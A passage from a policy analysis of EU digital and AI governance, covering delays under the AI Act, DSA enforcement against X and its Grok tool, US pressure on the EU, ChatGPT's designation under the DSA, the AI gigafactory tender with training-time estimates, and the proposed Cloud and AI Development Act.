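Governments had been just as slow with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Each had to appoint a national coordinator by February 2024. In May 2025 the Commission took Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the Court of Justice for failing to appoint one or to give it the necessary powers. With the AI Act, lawmakers instead postponed the duties that the missing authorities would have enforced. That protected companies from the effects of their governments' failures, but it also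 reduced the pressure on those governments to catch up.

Critics who see a retreat point out that the standards were never a legal condition for the duties. A company could have tested its hiring software for bias without an official standard, and companies that prepared on time spent money their competitors could save. Missing standards also can't explain why machinery was removed from the Act's direct scope, a change European machine builders had wanted. More than a hundred civil society organisations opposed the Commission's wider package of digital changes before it was published.

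Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite side. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and finds the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU has only given itself more time. If she is right, companies will complain about the same requirements again in 2027.

The new dates look mostly like a fix for an unrealistic timetable, while the changes for machinery and staff training look more like concessions to industry. For the *staying power* test, the reason for a delay matters less than whether a duty took effect on time. The high-risk duties missed their date, though the model duties took effect on time. A second postponement in 2027 would be much harder to excuse, because it is now clear how long standards take to write.

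The withdrawal of the AI liability directive is a clearer case of retreat. The Commission announced it in its annual work programme on 11 February 2025, the same day the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris. The speech can't have caused the decision, because the Commission had prepared the programme beforehand. The Commission said it withdrew the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Several governments and much of industry had opposed the directive, and the Commission gave up instead of proposing a narrower version.

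### The fine on X

The DSA is the closest precedent for the AI Act's model rules, since the same Commission department enforces both, mostly against American companies. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce the serious risks they create, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

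The Commission opened its case against X on 18 December 2023 and sent the company its preliminary findings in July 2024. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, according to *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026). X had let anyone buy the blue checkmark, which used to mark a verified identity, so users could mistake an impostor for the real person. The Commission also found that X's archive of advertisements was inadequate and that the company had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

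X challenged the fine in court but also offered to change its practices. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted its proposals on 15 July 2026. EDRi's *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), a press release from a digital rights group, had called the fine proof that the law "can bite". The promised changes support that claim better than the fine does, because the owner of X could easily afford €120 million. They are the best evidence for *compulsion* that the EU has from any of its digital laws on content, even though X did not agree to them until 940 days after the case opened.

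The fine covered the simpler part of the case. Anyone can see whether a checkmark is for sale, but proving that a platform did too little against illegal content or manipulation is much harder. The Commission was also investigating those issues, and the December decision left them open.

### Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could upload a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. Some of the people pictured were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, based on a sample.

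The Commission ordered X in early January to keep its internal documents about Grok, and X restricted the image tool the following week. On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report beforehand, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The same day, the Commission extended the 2023 case to examine more closely how X chooses which posts to show people.

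Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed mentioned Grok. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". For most of 2025, Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people. The DSA requires platforms to assess their service and its "related systems". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have covered it. Her argument is persuasive, since users could call up Grok by replying to a post. If X were right to leave Grok out, any platform could add a risky AI feature and exclude it from its own risk assessment.

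By early December the Commission had not reached a decision. Vergnolle treats the case as a test of the whole DSA, because hardly any content is more clearly illegal than sexual images of children. She also asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it hadn't yet enforced its existing rules. The ban does fill a gap, because the DSA's risk duties apply to X but not to an undressing app with a few thousand users. But X's case doesn't depend on the ban, so a missing law can't explain the delay.

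### How Washington responded

On the day X was fined, Chan (2025) wrote in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* that the penalty risked reviving tensions with Washington over free speech. In August 2025 President Trump had already threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. In November, five days after the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers in Brussels that they could get lower steel and aluminium tariffs if they changed their digital rules.

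Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. On 16 December the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named possible targets, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. They included Thierry Breton, who had overseen the DSA as a European commissioner, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the group that would soon estimate the number of Grok images.

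On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X's challenge to the fine at the EU's General Court, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). Regnier answered that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens and that the Commission was ready to defend its case.

The Commission has kept the fine in place and continued to bring cases. It opened the Grok investigation about a month after the visa bans. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from fraudulent advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the US government wanted to stop the EU from enforcing the DSA against American companies, it has failed so far.

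Pressure may have affected when the Commission acted and how much it asked for. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commission had delayed its decision on X during trade talks with the United States. In September it held back a competition fine on Google for a few days after its own trade commissioner objected, then imposed it. American newspapers had reported that X might face a fine of more than $1 billion. The actual fine was lower, but this doesn't prove that the Commission gave in, because the fine covered only part of the case. Still, officials know a larger fine would have provoked a stronger reaction.

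These disputes are an imperfect guide to frontier AI. Washington could threaten European exports and officials over the DSA, but it had little to gain from cutting Europeans off from X. In a dispute over frontier AI, it could withhold the models themselves, as the June export order showed. If the Commission fined an American AI developer, the United States could also retaliate against Mistral, which appeared on the list of possible targets and is the only European company that competes with that developer at the frontier.

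### Two years for a decision

X waited 718 days from the opening of the case to the fine, or nearly two years. Other DSA cases have moved at very different speeds:

| Case | Opened | Latest step | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, rewards for watching videos | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | 105 days |
| X, checkmarks, advertisements and data | 18 December 2023 | Fine, 5 December 2025 | 718 days |
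| Meta, fraudulent advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, 3 December 2026 | About 31 months |
| Grok on X | 26 January 2026 | No decision by 3 December 2026 | 311 days so far |

If the Grok case takes as long as the first X case, the Commission will decide it in mid-January 2028. If the Commission opens an investigation into OpenAI on 1 January 2027 and works at the same pace, it will reach a decision on 19 December 2028. A developer that replaces its main model every four months would have gone through nearly six generations by then.

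By then, hardly anyone would still be using the original model, so an order to withdraw it would achieve little. A decision about the developer's methods would remain useful for longer. If the Commission found that OpenAI's test environments were too weak, the finding would matter for any later model tested in the same way. The Commission should therefore build its cases around a company's methods and use a particular model mainly as evidence. A fine can also deter other companies years later, but only if they expect the Commission to finish the case.

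The Commission can act faster, as the TikTok Lite case shows. TikTok had launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people with vouchers for watching videos, without first assessing whether this could be addictive. The Commission threatened to suspend the rewards while it investigated, and TikTok suspended them itself within two days. TikTok later promised never to bring them back in the EU, and the Commission made the promise binding. The company had little to lose because the programme was new and small. OpenAI would fight much harder over its main model, but might accept a similar deal over a single risky feature.

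The AI Act also allows binding commitments, but it has no separate procedure, like the DSA's, for urgent interim orders against models. The Commission will therefore need to open investigations early and accept fixes instead of imposing fines where it can. A company that fixes its security in 105 days protects people better than one that pays a fine two years later, even if this approach may look lenient.

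### What ChatGPT's designation adds

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

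OpenAI will have to assess how ChatGPT might affect children, mental health, elections and public security, then reduce the risks it finds. It must also pay for independent audits and publish an archive of the advertisements it shows. The DSA concentrates on the effects of a service used by millions of people, while the AI Act's model rules concentrate on what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack. A model that passes every weapons test could still give voters the wrong election date or encourage a depressed teenager to withdraw from their friends.

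The designation also lets approved researchers outside the Commission request internal data from OpenAI to study these risks, and lets others collect whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The AI Act gives independent researchers no comparable right. With this data, a university could measure how often ChatGPT sends readers to news sites, or whether OpenAI's safeguards for children work. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is already using this data-access right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from the press. Such research would improve the EU's *knowledge* without adding officials to the AI Office.

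It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. The Commission designated it as a search engine, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", the term the Grok case also depends on. A clear decision against X would therefore make it hard for OpenAI to leave ordinary conversations out of its risk assessment. If the Commission takes until 2028 to decide, OpenAI could file its first reports under a narrower reading of the duties.

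A designation based on user numbers also misses dangerous models that have few users. About 200 organisations used Claude Mythos, so the DSA's strictest duties would never have applied to it, however good it was at hacking.

ChatGPT's designation places it under three sets of EU rules, which cover the model, the finished AI system and the search engine. The AI Office supervises the first two, while other officials in the same department handle the third, the DSA. The Omnibus's preamble directs the two teams to coordinate, but allows them to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI's DSA audit showed that ChatGPT's safeguards fail in long conversations, the DSA team could act on it, but the AI Office would need OpenAI's consent to use the audit in an AI Act case. Without that consent, it would have to request the same information again.

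## The AI gigafactories

ChatGPT now falls under three sets of EU rules, but it runs mostly in American-owned data centres. Regulation alone cannot change that, because someone has to buy the chips, build the data centres and pay for the electricity. The EU's largest attempt to make that happen is its AI gigafactory programme.

### Europe's share of the world's computing power

Nobody publishes a full count of the world's AI chips, so researchers estimate the total from trade data or known data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and Chinese production figures that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving 18 percent for everyone else, including Europe.

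Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, draws on a list of known and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. It puts Europe's current share of capacity, measured in electrical power, at roughly 5 percent, down from 6 to 7 percent in early 2025. The list may include sites that companies never build and omit sites they have not yet announced. The European figure includes Norway and the United Kingdom, so the EU's own share is smaller.

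*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, measures computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. By this count, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the beginning of 2026 and the United States about 1.4 million. Epoch AI put the world total at around 20 million, so the RAND figures must leave out most chips on both sides of the Atlantic. The ratio is more trustworthy than the totals. The United States has about 11 times as much computing power as Europe by the RAND count, and about 14 times as much according to the other two estimates combined.

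The forecasts don't show Europe catching up. Europe 2031 projects that European capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, but the rest of the world is building nearly as fast. Europe's share of world capacity would rise to 8 percent in 2028 and then fall back to just over 5 percent. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect a smaller gap in 2030. If Europe completes every confirmed and likely project, they expect it to have 3.2 million H100-equivalents, compared with at least 19.4 million in the United States.

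Until recently, training a frontier model required a single very large site, and the gap is wider when comparing individual sites. The EU's 19 AI factories have up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, according to Sieker (2025). The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk announced in 2025 that the site would start with 550,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100. That is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or 55 times as many as the largest AI factory has.

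Unlike the gigafactories, the AI factories mainly serve researchers and young companies. They grew out of a programme for scientific supercomputers, which Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024) judged unsuited to building AI models. Thirteen smaller "antennas" extend the network to more countries.

### What the EU is offering to buy

In January 2026, Regulation 2026/150 allowed EuroHPC to support much larger sites, and on 30 July EuroHPC invited companies to bid. The call is for up to seven gigafactories in at least seven member states (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Each must have at least three to four times as many of the most advanced AI processors as the strongest AI factory has today (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). *Europe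 opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives the minimum as 100,000 chips.

The EU won't own these sites. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the regulation let EuroHPC either help to pay for the machines or promise to buy time on them, and that the tender uses only the second option. A consortium of companies and investors must raise the money, build the data centre and buy the chips. Once the site is running, the EU and the host state pay for a guaranteed share of its computing time. EuroHPC expected these payments to run for about five years, the usual working life of the equipment. This commitment should make it easier for the consortium to borrow, because part of its income is certain.

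The EU can pay at most 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the host state must at least match that contribution. If the equipment costs €4 billion, as in Lockwood's example, the EU can pay up to €680 million. If the host state pays the same amount, the public share is €1.36 billion. The consortium has to find the other €2.64 billion, plus the cost of the building and of running the site.

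EuroHPC divided the call into two lots, one for smaller and one for larger sites. The European Commission's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform gives the terms:

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money per site in phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Further EU money per site in phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Processors in phase one, compared with the strongest AI factory | At least as many | Up to twice as many |
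| Processors in phase two | At least three times as many | At least four times as many |

The EU can contribute up to €5 billion across all seven sites, and equal national contributions would bring total public funding to €10 billion. The Commission expects this to attract at least €20 billion in private investment.

However, the EU has committed only the €1 billion for phase one. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget that begins in 2028, which all 27 governments must approve. If they cut the programme, the sites could stop after phase one, when a Lot 1 gigafactory needs no more processors than an existing AI factory has.

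### Deadlines and bidders

EuroHPC had planned to open the call in February 2026 or later. It opened the call in July, with a deadline of 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that no bids had arrived and that the deadline was now 3 December. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline didn't prove much, since companies usually submit bids this large in the last few days.

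On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for Lot 1 to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit funding. A site can't get EU support without a contribution from its host state, and 18 states had signed the joint purchasing agreement when the call opened. Lot 2 initially kept its December deadline, presumably because the states interested in a larger site were further ahead. In late November EuroHPC extended that deadline to 30 December, according to an Unternehmen-Heute report citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt.

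EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. That schedule is now unrealistic for Lot 1. If EuroHPC selects those sites in the spring, they might not open until autumn 2028, and could take longer to reach full size.

The most detailed recent plan is for AI Gigafactory Northern. Its members are Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). They want to connect sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia with one in Sweden, but by mid-November they had not found a location for the Swedish site.

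In France, the cloud company Scaleway leads a group called AION, which includes Hugging Face and the chip designer SiPearl. Lockwood reports that AION eventually wants 200 megawatts and the equivalent of 288,000 H100 chips, nearly three times the minimum. Spain and Portugal plan a €4 billion site at Móra la Nova in Catalonia, led by Telefónica. It would start with 54 megawatts and could grow to 179. But in September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the bid as far from meeting the EU's deadlines.

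Germany wants at least one gigafactory, and several groups there are competing to build one. Deutsche Telekom has discussed a bid with the Canadian investor Brookfield, and Bavaria leads another bid near Schweinfurt. The construction company Hochtief was preparing a third bid with Vodafone and the cloud provider Ionos, but Unternehmen-Heute reported on 3 December that both partners had left. Romania also has a consortium, but it lacks a clear industrial leader and the country was not among the 18 that had signed the purchasing agreement. In *Sliby vs. realita*, Sedlák blames bureaucracy for delaying the Czech bid.

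Independent experts and a financial institution will evaluate the bids without the member states. But the states sit on the governing board that makes the final choice, and nearly every large country wants a site.

### How long a training run would take

Dividing the size of a training run by a data centre's speed gives the time it takes. If each H100 achieves 40 percent of its peak of about 10^15 operations per second, a gigafactory with 100,000 such chips completes

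100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second.

At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, takes 250,000 seconds, or about three days. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about 290 days. The same calculation for three sites gives:

| Site | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI factory (25,000 H100-equivalents) | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
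| Gigafactory (100,000) | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| First stage of Colossus 2 (1.4 million) | 5 hours | 2 days | 21 days |

A gigafactory could therefore take about three days to train a model that counts as systemic-risk under European law. The legal threshold is now low compared with the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, so 10^27 is a better guide to the current frontier. A European developer could train a model of that size in one gigafactory, but a competitor that replaces its main model every four months would have released two more by the time the training finished.

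The H100 dates from 2022, and consortia will buy newer chips. The call sets a minimum number of processors, while the original plan, as Sieker describes it, counted H100-equivalents. With 100,000 Blackwell chips, the 290 days fall to about 116, and the chips on sale in 2028 will be faster still. But American developers will buy them too. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, a sixfold increase in two years. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

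The calculation also assumes that one developer gets the whole site. EuroHPC wants gigafactories to serve researchers, public bodies and businesses, particularly small ones. A developer with a third of the H100s would need about 870 days for its run of 10^27 FLOP.

Besides training the final model, a frontier developer has to run many smaller experiments beforehand and serve millions of users afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power for all these purposes at the end of 2025, or 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents. If the strongest AI factory has 25,000 H100-equivalents, all seven gigafactories at their minimum size would have 600,000, or 20 to 30 percent of what OpenAI was already using.

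More computing power won't give Europe good training data or people who know how to run a very large training job. Sieker's policy brief, which the Bertelsmann Stiftung published with the think tank interface, criticises the Commission for apparently assuming that Europe is behind mainly because it lacks computing power. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele think the main cause is a lack of European capital. If they are right, the EU is addressing a symptom, although cheaper computing time would let a developer spend more of its money on staff.

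### Who would train a frontier model in Europe?

The most likely user is Mistral, which three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded in Paris in 2023. In 2025 it announced a data centre south of Paris with 18,000 Nvidia chips. A gigafactory would have more than five times as many, but Mistral would have to pay to use them. Using 100,000 chips for 290 days takes about 700 million chip-hours, which at €2 an hour would cost €1.4 billion, most of the €1.7 billion Mistral raised in September 2025.

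The public share of computing time could lower this cost. EuroHPC lets member states manage and allocate the time they receive, so France could offer some of its share to Mistral. France would have to justify the choice to other French developers and show that it complies with the EU's limits on state aid. Even so, this option is the best argument for the programme as a way to support a frontier developer, because no other European scheme could provide as much computing time.

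Europe has few other candidates. Aleph Alpha in Germany stopped competing with the largest American models in 2024 and turned to helping companies and governments use AI. Public projects are much smaller. OpenEuroLLM, a project by 20 European universities, companies and computing centres to develop open models, started in 2025 with about €37 million. A German model called Soofi is being trained in a Deutsche Telekom data centre in Munich, according to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*.

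Some researchers want governments to build a joint European laboratory instead, often called a "CERN for AI" after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states share. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a design for one in 2025 and estimated it would cost €30 to 35 billion over the first three years. That is about as much as the entire gigafactory programme, but it would pay for one organisation with its own researchers and a common goal. Such a laboratory could let outside safety researchers observe a frontier model's development from the beginning, which no company offers them now.

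The difficulties would be mostly political. Governments would have to agree where to put the laboratory, how far above public-sector salaries to pay its staff, and who may use a model that is good at hacking. The Commission has so far chosen a far more modest project, RAISE, which it launched in November 2025 with €107 million for its pilot phase. RAISE is a network that gives scientists computing power and funding for AI.

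### Seven sites or one

A single site with 600,000 chips would be much more useful for frontier training than seven with an average of 86,000. The EU first planned five gigafactories and raised the number to seven after strong interest, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Politics explains the decision to spread the chips across several sites better than engineering does, because each host state pays for the site on its own territory, and a government will find it hard to justify to voters paying for a data centre in another country.

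Spreading the sites makes it easier to secure power. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele point out that electricity companies are more willing to promise power to several smaller sites than to one that needs several gigawatts, and that developers can apply for the connections in parallel. They propose distributed training, in which data centres in different places work on the same model and regularly exchange their results. If all seven gigafactories worked together without losing speed, their 600,000 chips would complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 48 days.

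In practice they would be slower, because the sites would have to send large amounts of data to one another. They would also need fast fibre connections, compatible equipment and contracts that let a single customer book all the sites for the same weeks. Seven competing consortia have little reason to arrange this. EuroHPC could make these arrangements a condition of buying computing time from the consortia, and this would be cheaper before they choose their equipment. The Nordic and Baltic group, which already plans to run four sites as one facility, would be a good place to try it.

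### Who will pay for the rest?

Public buyers will use only part of each gigafactory, and it is doubtful whether Europe has enough other customers. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November that the tender was somewhat disappointing. According to Bernhard, Höttges had expected public buyers to use 30 to 35 percent of a site's capacity but now expects 10 to 15 percent at most. Höttges also said that operators must keep 60 percent of capacity available for public bodies, and that his investors can't finance this. On those figures, an operator would have to reserve about half the site for public bodies that might not use it. Höttges was negotiating in public, and his company hadn't decided whether to invest, so he had reason to make the terms sound bad.

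Deutsche Telekom's data centre in Munich sold out within months of opening, to customers including Siemens and Daimler Truck. The company is doubling the number of chips there and raising the site's power to 20 megawatts. This shows that European industry will pay for computing power located in Europe. But Höttges expects a gigafactory to need at least 100 megawatts, so its operator would have to find at least five times as many customers of this kind.

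According to Open Future, the tender lets hyperscalers such as Amazon and Microsoft act as major customers, particularly in the early years, and the services they sell from the site may be exempt from the programme's sovereignty conditions. Operators must then show how they will attract more European customers over time. By contrast, the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, had asked EuroHPC in March to give European users priority and require approval before anyone else received capacity, in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026).

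EuroHPC's choice is defensible as long as the publicly bought share remains under European control. A half-empty gigafactory would go bankrupt, and a large American customer could keep it open until European demand grows. But if that customer signs for ten years, European developers who need the chips in 2030 might not be able to get them. Limiting the length of such contracts would address this problem better than banning foreign customers.

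Nearly all the advanced chips will be American. Consortia may buy from Europe or from "likeminded" countries. After the EU's trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, but these wouldn't override an American export ban. But a chip already in a European data centre would keep working after a ban, whereas Fable 5 disappeared within hours. Europe would feel a chip ban gradually, as its equipment aged and it couldn't buy replacements, and would have a few years to respond.

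### Can computing power help to govern other people's models?

Regulators don't need a gigafactory to test models. Suppose the AI Office tests an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters by having it write a billion tokens in response to questions. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the test needs 8 × 10^20 operations. A hundred H100s running at 10 percent of their peak would finish in less than a day, and the AI factories have thousands. For a closed model such as Claude, European chips make no difference, because the model runs on the provider's computers.

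Studying how dangerous behaviour develops during training takes more computing power, but 1,000 chips could train a model using 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The AI Office would learn more from a small guaranteed share of an existing AI factory, and the staff to use it, than from waiting for a gigafactory to open in 2028.

The EU could use the gigafactories to check the training computation that developers report. A data centre operator knows which customer used how many chips and for how long. If EuroHPC's contracts required operators to report very large training runs to the AI Office, the Office could compare those reports with the developers' notifications. This check would cover only training in the gigafactories, which would be a small share of the world's total, and it would fail if large foreign customers were exempt.

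If Washington or the Commission suspended an American model, hospitals and ministries could switch to a European or open-weight one only if a data centre had free chips that day. Governments would have to pay operators to keep some capacity in reserve, as they pay for emergency oil stocks. Höttges' complaint about idle chips gives an idea of how expensive this would be.

Europe 2031 also claims, more broadly, that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut Europe off if it owns a meaningful share of the world's computing power. In its scenario, American restrictions begin only in 2029, as AI World points out, so the export order of June 2026 made the question urgent three years early. The claim is plausible if American developers depend on data centres in Europe, because they would then have something to lose in a dispute. They could probably manage without European data centres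 that held 5 percent of the world's capacity. Europe 2031's more ambitious version, with a share of 15 percent by 2031, would give European governments more leverage.

Who owns a data centre matters as much as where it is. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, and estimates of Europe's share include data centres that such companies own in Europe. A European government could threaten to seize an American-owned data centre, but the threat would scare off other investors, and the government wouldn't get the models' weights if the owner had deleted them first. A European-owned gigafactory at least keeps running in such a dispute, and its operator can decide to serve European customers first.

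## The Cloud and AI Development Act

The gigafactories would give public bodies guaranteed computing time at up to seven sites. Most European companies and ministries would still rent their computing power from commercial clouds, a market dominated by American companies. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a law for this wider market, the Cloud and AI Development Act. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), the act is central to the Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package, which also includes a new law on chips.

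Three hyperscalers from outside the EU (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) control over 70 percent of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The share of EU providers fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there. Their revenue still roughly tripled between 2017 and 2024, because the market grew about sixfold by the research firm Synergy's estimate. The Commission considers this dependence dangerous because foreign laws can force a cloud company to hand over data and a foreign decision can interrupt its service. It also thinks Europe has too few data centres, most of them in a handful of places.

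### Permits within a year, but not electricity

Each member state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone". Authorities would carry out the environmental and planning assessments for the whole zone in advance and issue a single baseline permit. A company that builds there would need further permits only for anything the baseline permit does not cover. One office could help it with all its applications, and the authorities would have to decide within 12 months of receiving a complete application.

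The baseline permit doesn't cover the connection to the electricity grid, which is often the slowest step. The energy think tank Ember reported in 2025 that new data centres in Europe's main hubs, such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Dublin, waited an average of seven to ten years for a connection. Suppose a developer applies for the permit and the connection at the same time. If the connection takes seven years, cutting the permit from three years to one doesn't bring the opening forward. Where the grid has spare capacity and the connection takes a year, the same cut brings the opening forward by two years.

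The Commission wants to steer data centres towards places with enough power. Governments would have to consider grid capacity when they choose a zone and, where appropriate, analyse the zone's energy needs at least every three years. Grid operators would have to take "due account" of this analysis in their plans. That should help in the long run, but the proposal sets no deadline for grid connections. The EU could hardly go much further, because the treaties leave much of energy policy to national governments.

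The Commission could also designate individual data centres as strategic projects, which would make them eligible for EU funds and national support. A project would have to meet two of five criteria: serving essential public functions, using highly sustainable or innovative technology, supporting the electricity grid, using European chips or servers, and relieving a regional shortage of computing power. None of the criteria concerns ownership, so Microsoft could qualify by building a data centre with its own solar farm and batteries in a region short of computing power. The construction rules could therefore increase both Europe's computing capacity and the American share of it.

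The aim of the Act is to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, which means growth of 17 to 25 percent a year. In March, *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (Virkkunen, 2026) still promised the tripling by 2030.

One chapter deals directly with frontier AI. If at least three member states pool computing time for a European frontier project, the EU would have to match their contribution, up to the limit of its share of EuroHPC's machines. Three countries that each gave 10 million hours on H100 chips would then have 60 million hours in total. At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, that is enough for a training run of about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the AI Act's threshold but less than a tenth of what today's frontier runs use.

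### Four levels of cloud

For clouds that sell to public bodies, the Commission proposes four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria, of which these matter most:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks** | The provider itself | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |
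| **Servers** | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU |
| **Staff** | No general rule | In the EU | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| **Foreign owner** | Allowed | Allowed if it can't reach the data or disrupt the service | Only from an associated country | Not allowed |
| **Foreign software** | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards and a migration plan | Allowed with safeguards and a migration plan | Not if a foreign company controls its development |
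| **Foreign chips** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Every public body would have to use at least level 1. Every two years, governments would assess which public activities matter for "public order", for example in defence, policing or health care, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. About 70 percent of public activities would stay at level 1, according to *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026). Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* puts the most critical tier, which includes defence, at roughly 1 percent.

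From level 2 upwards, the provider chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the provider other audit-related services in the previous year. The auditor must get access to the provider's premises and data, and the provider must submit the audit for review every year. The authority in the provider's home country then has 60 days to assess the evidence. If it intends to approve the cloud, the other member states have 60 days to object, and the Commission settles any remaining dispute.

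Afterwards, only the home country would enforce the rules. Since Microsoft and Google run much of their European business from Dublin, a small Irish authority could end up supervising clouds that hold the files of German courts and Spanish hospitals. Other governments could ask it to investigate, and it would have two months to reply.

### An American-owned cloud takes the test

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026 for customers with these worries. Amazon designed it to keep working if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. German companies with managers and staff in the EU run it separately from Amazon's other clouds, but Amazon owns it.

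It should reach level 1 easily because the operator is a European company and its servers and customers' data are in Europe. A foreign-owned provider must also show that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a rule, so Alibaba's cloud would probably fail this test. The United States has no comparable general rule.

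Level 2 is harder because of the conditions on foreign control. Amazon's subsidiary would have to show an auditor that it has measures to prevent its parent from restricting the service, foreigners from gaining access to customers' data, and a foreign government or company from disrupting the service. It would also need measures to avoid having to enforce foreign sanctions. The CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, requires companies within US jurisdiction to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad. A ministry can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the key, but it's harder to protect files while the cloud is processing them. Disruption is a greater problem because Amazon can replace the German managers and must itself obey American export rules. The subsidiary might keep running for months on its existing software, but its parent could eventually be forbidden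 to send security updates.

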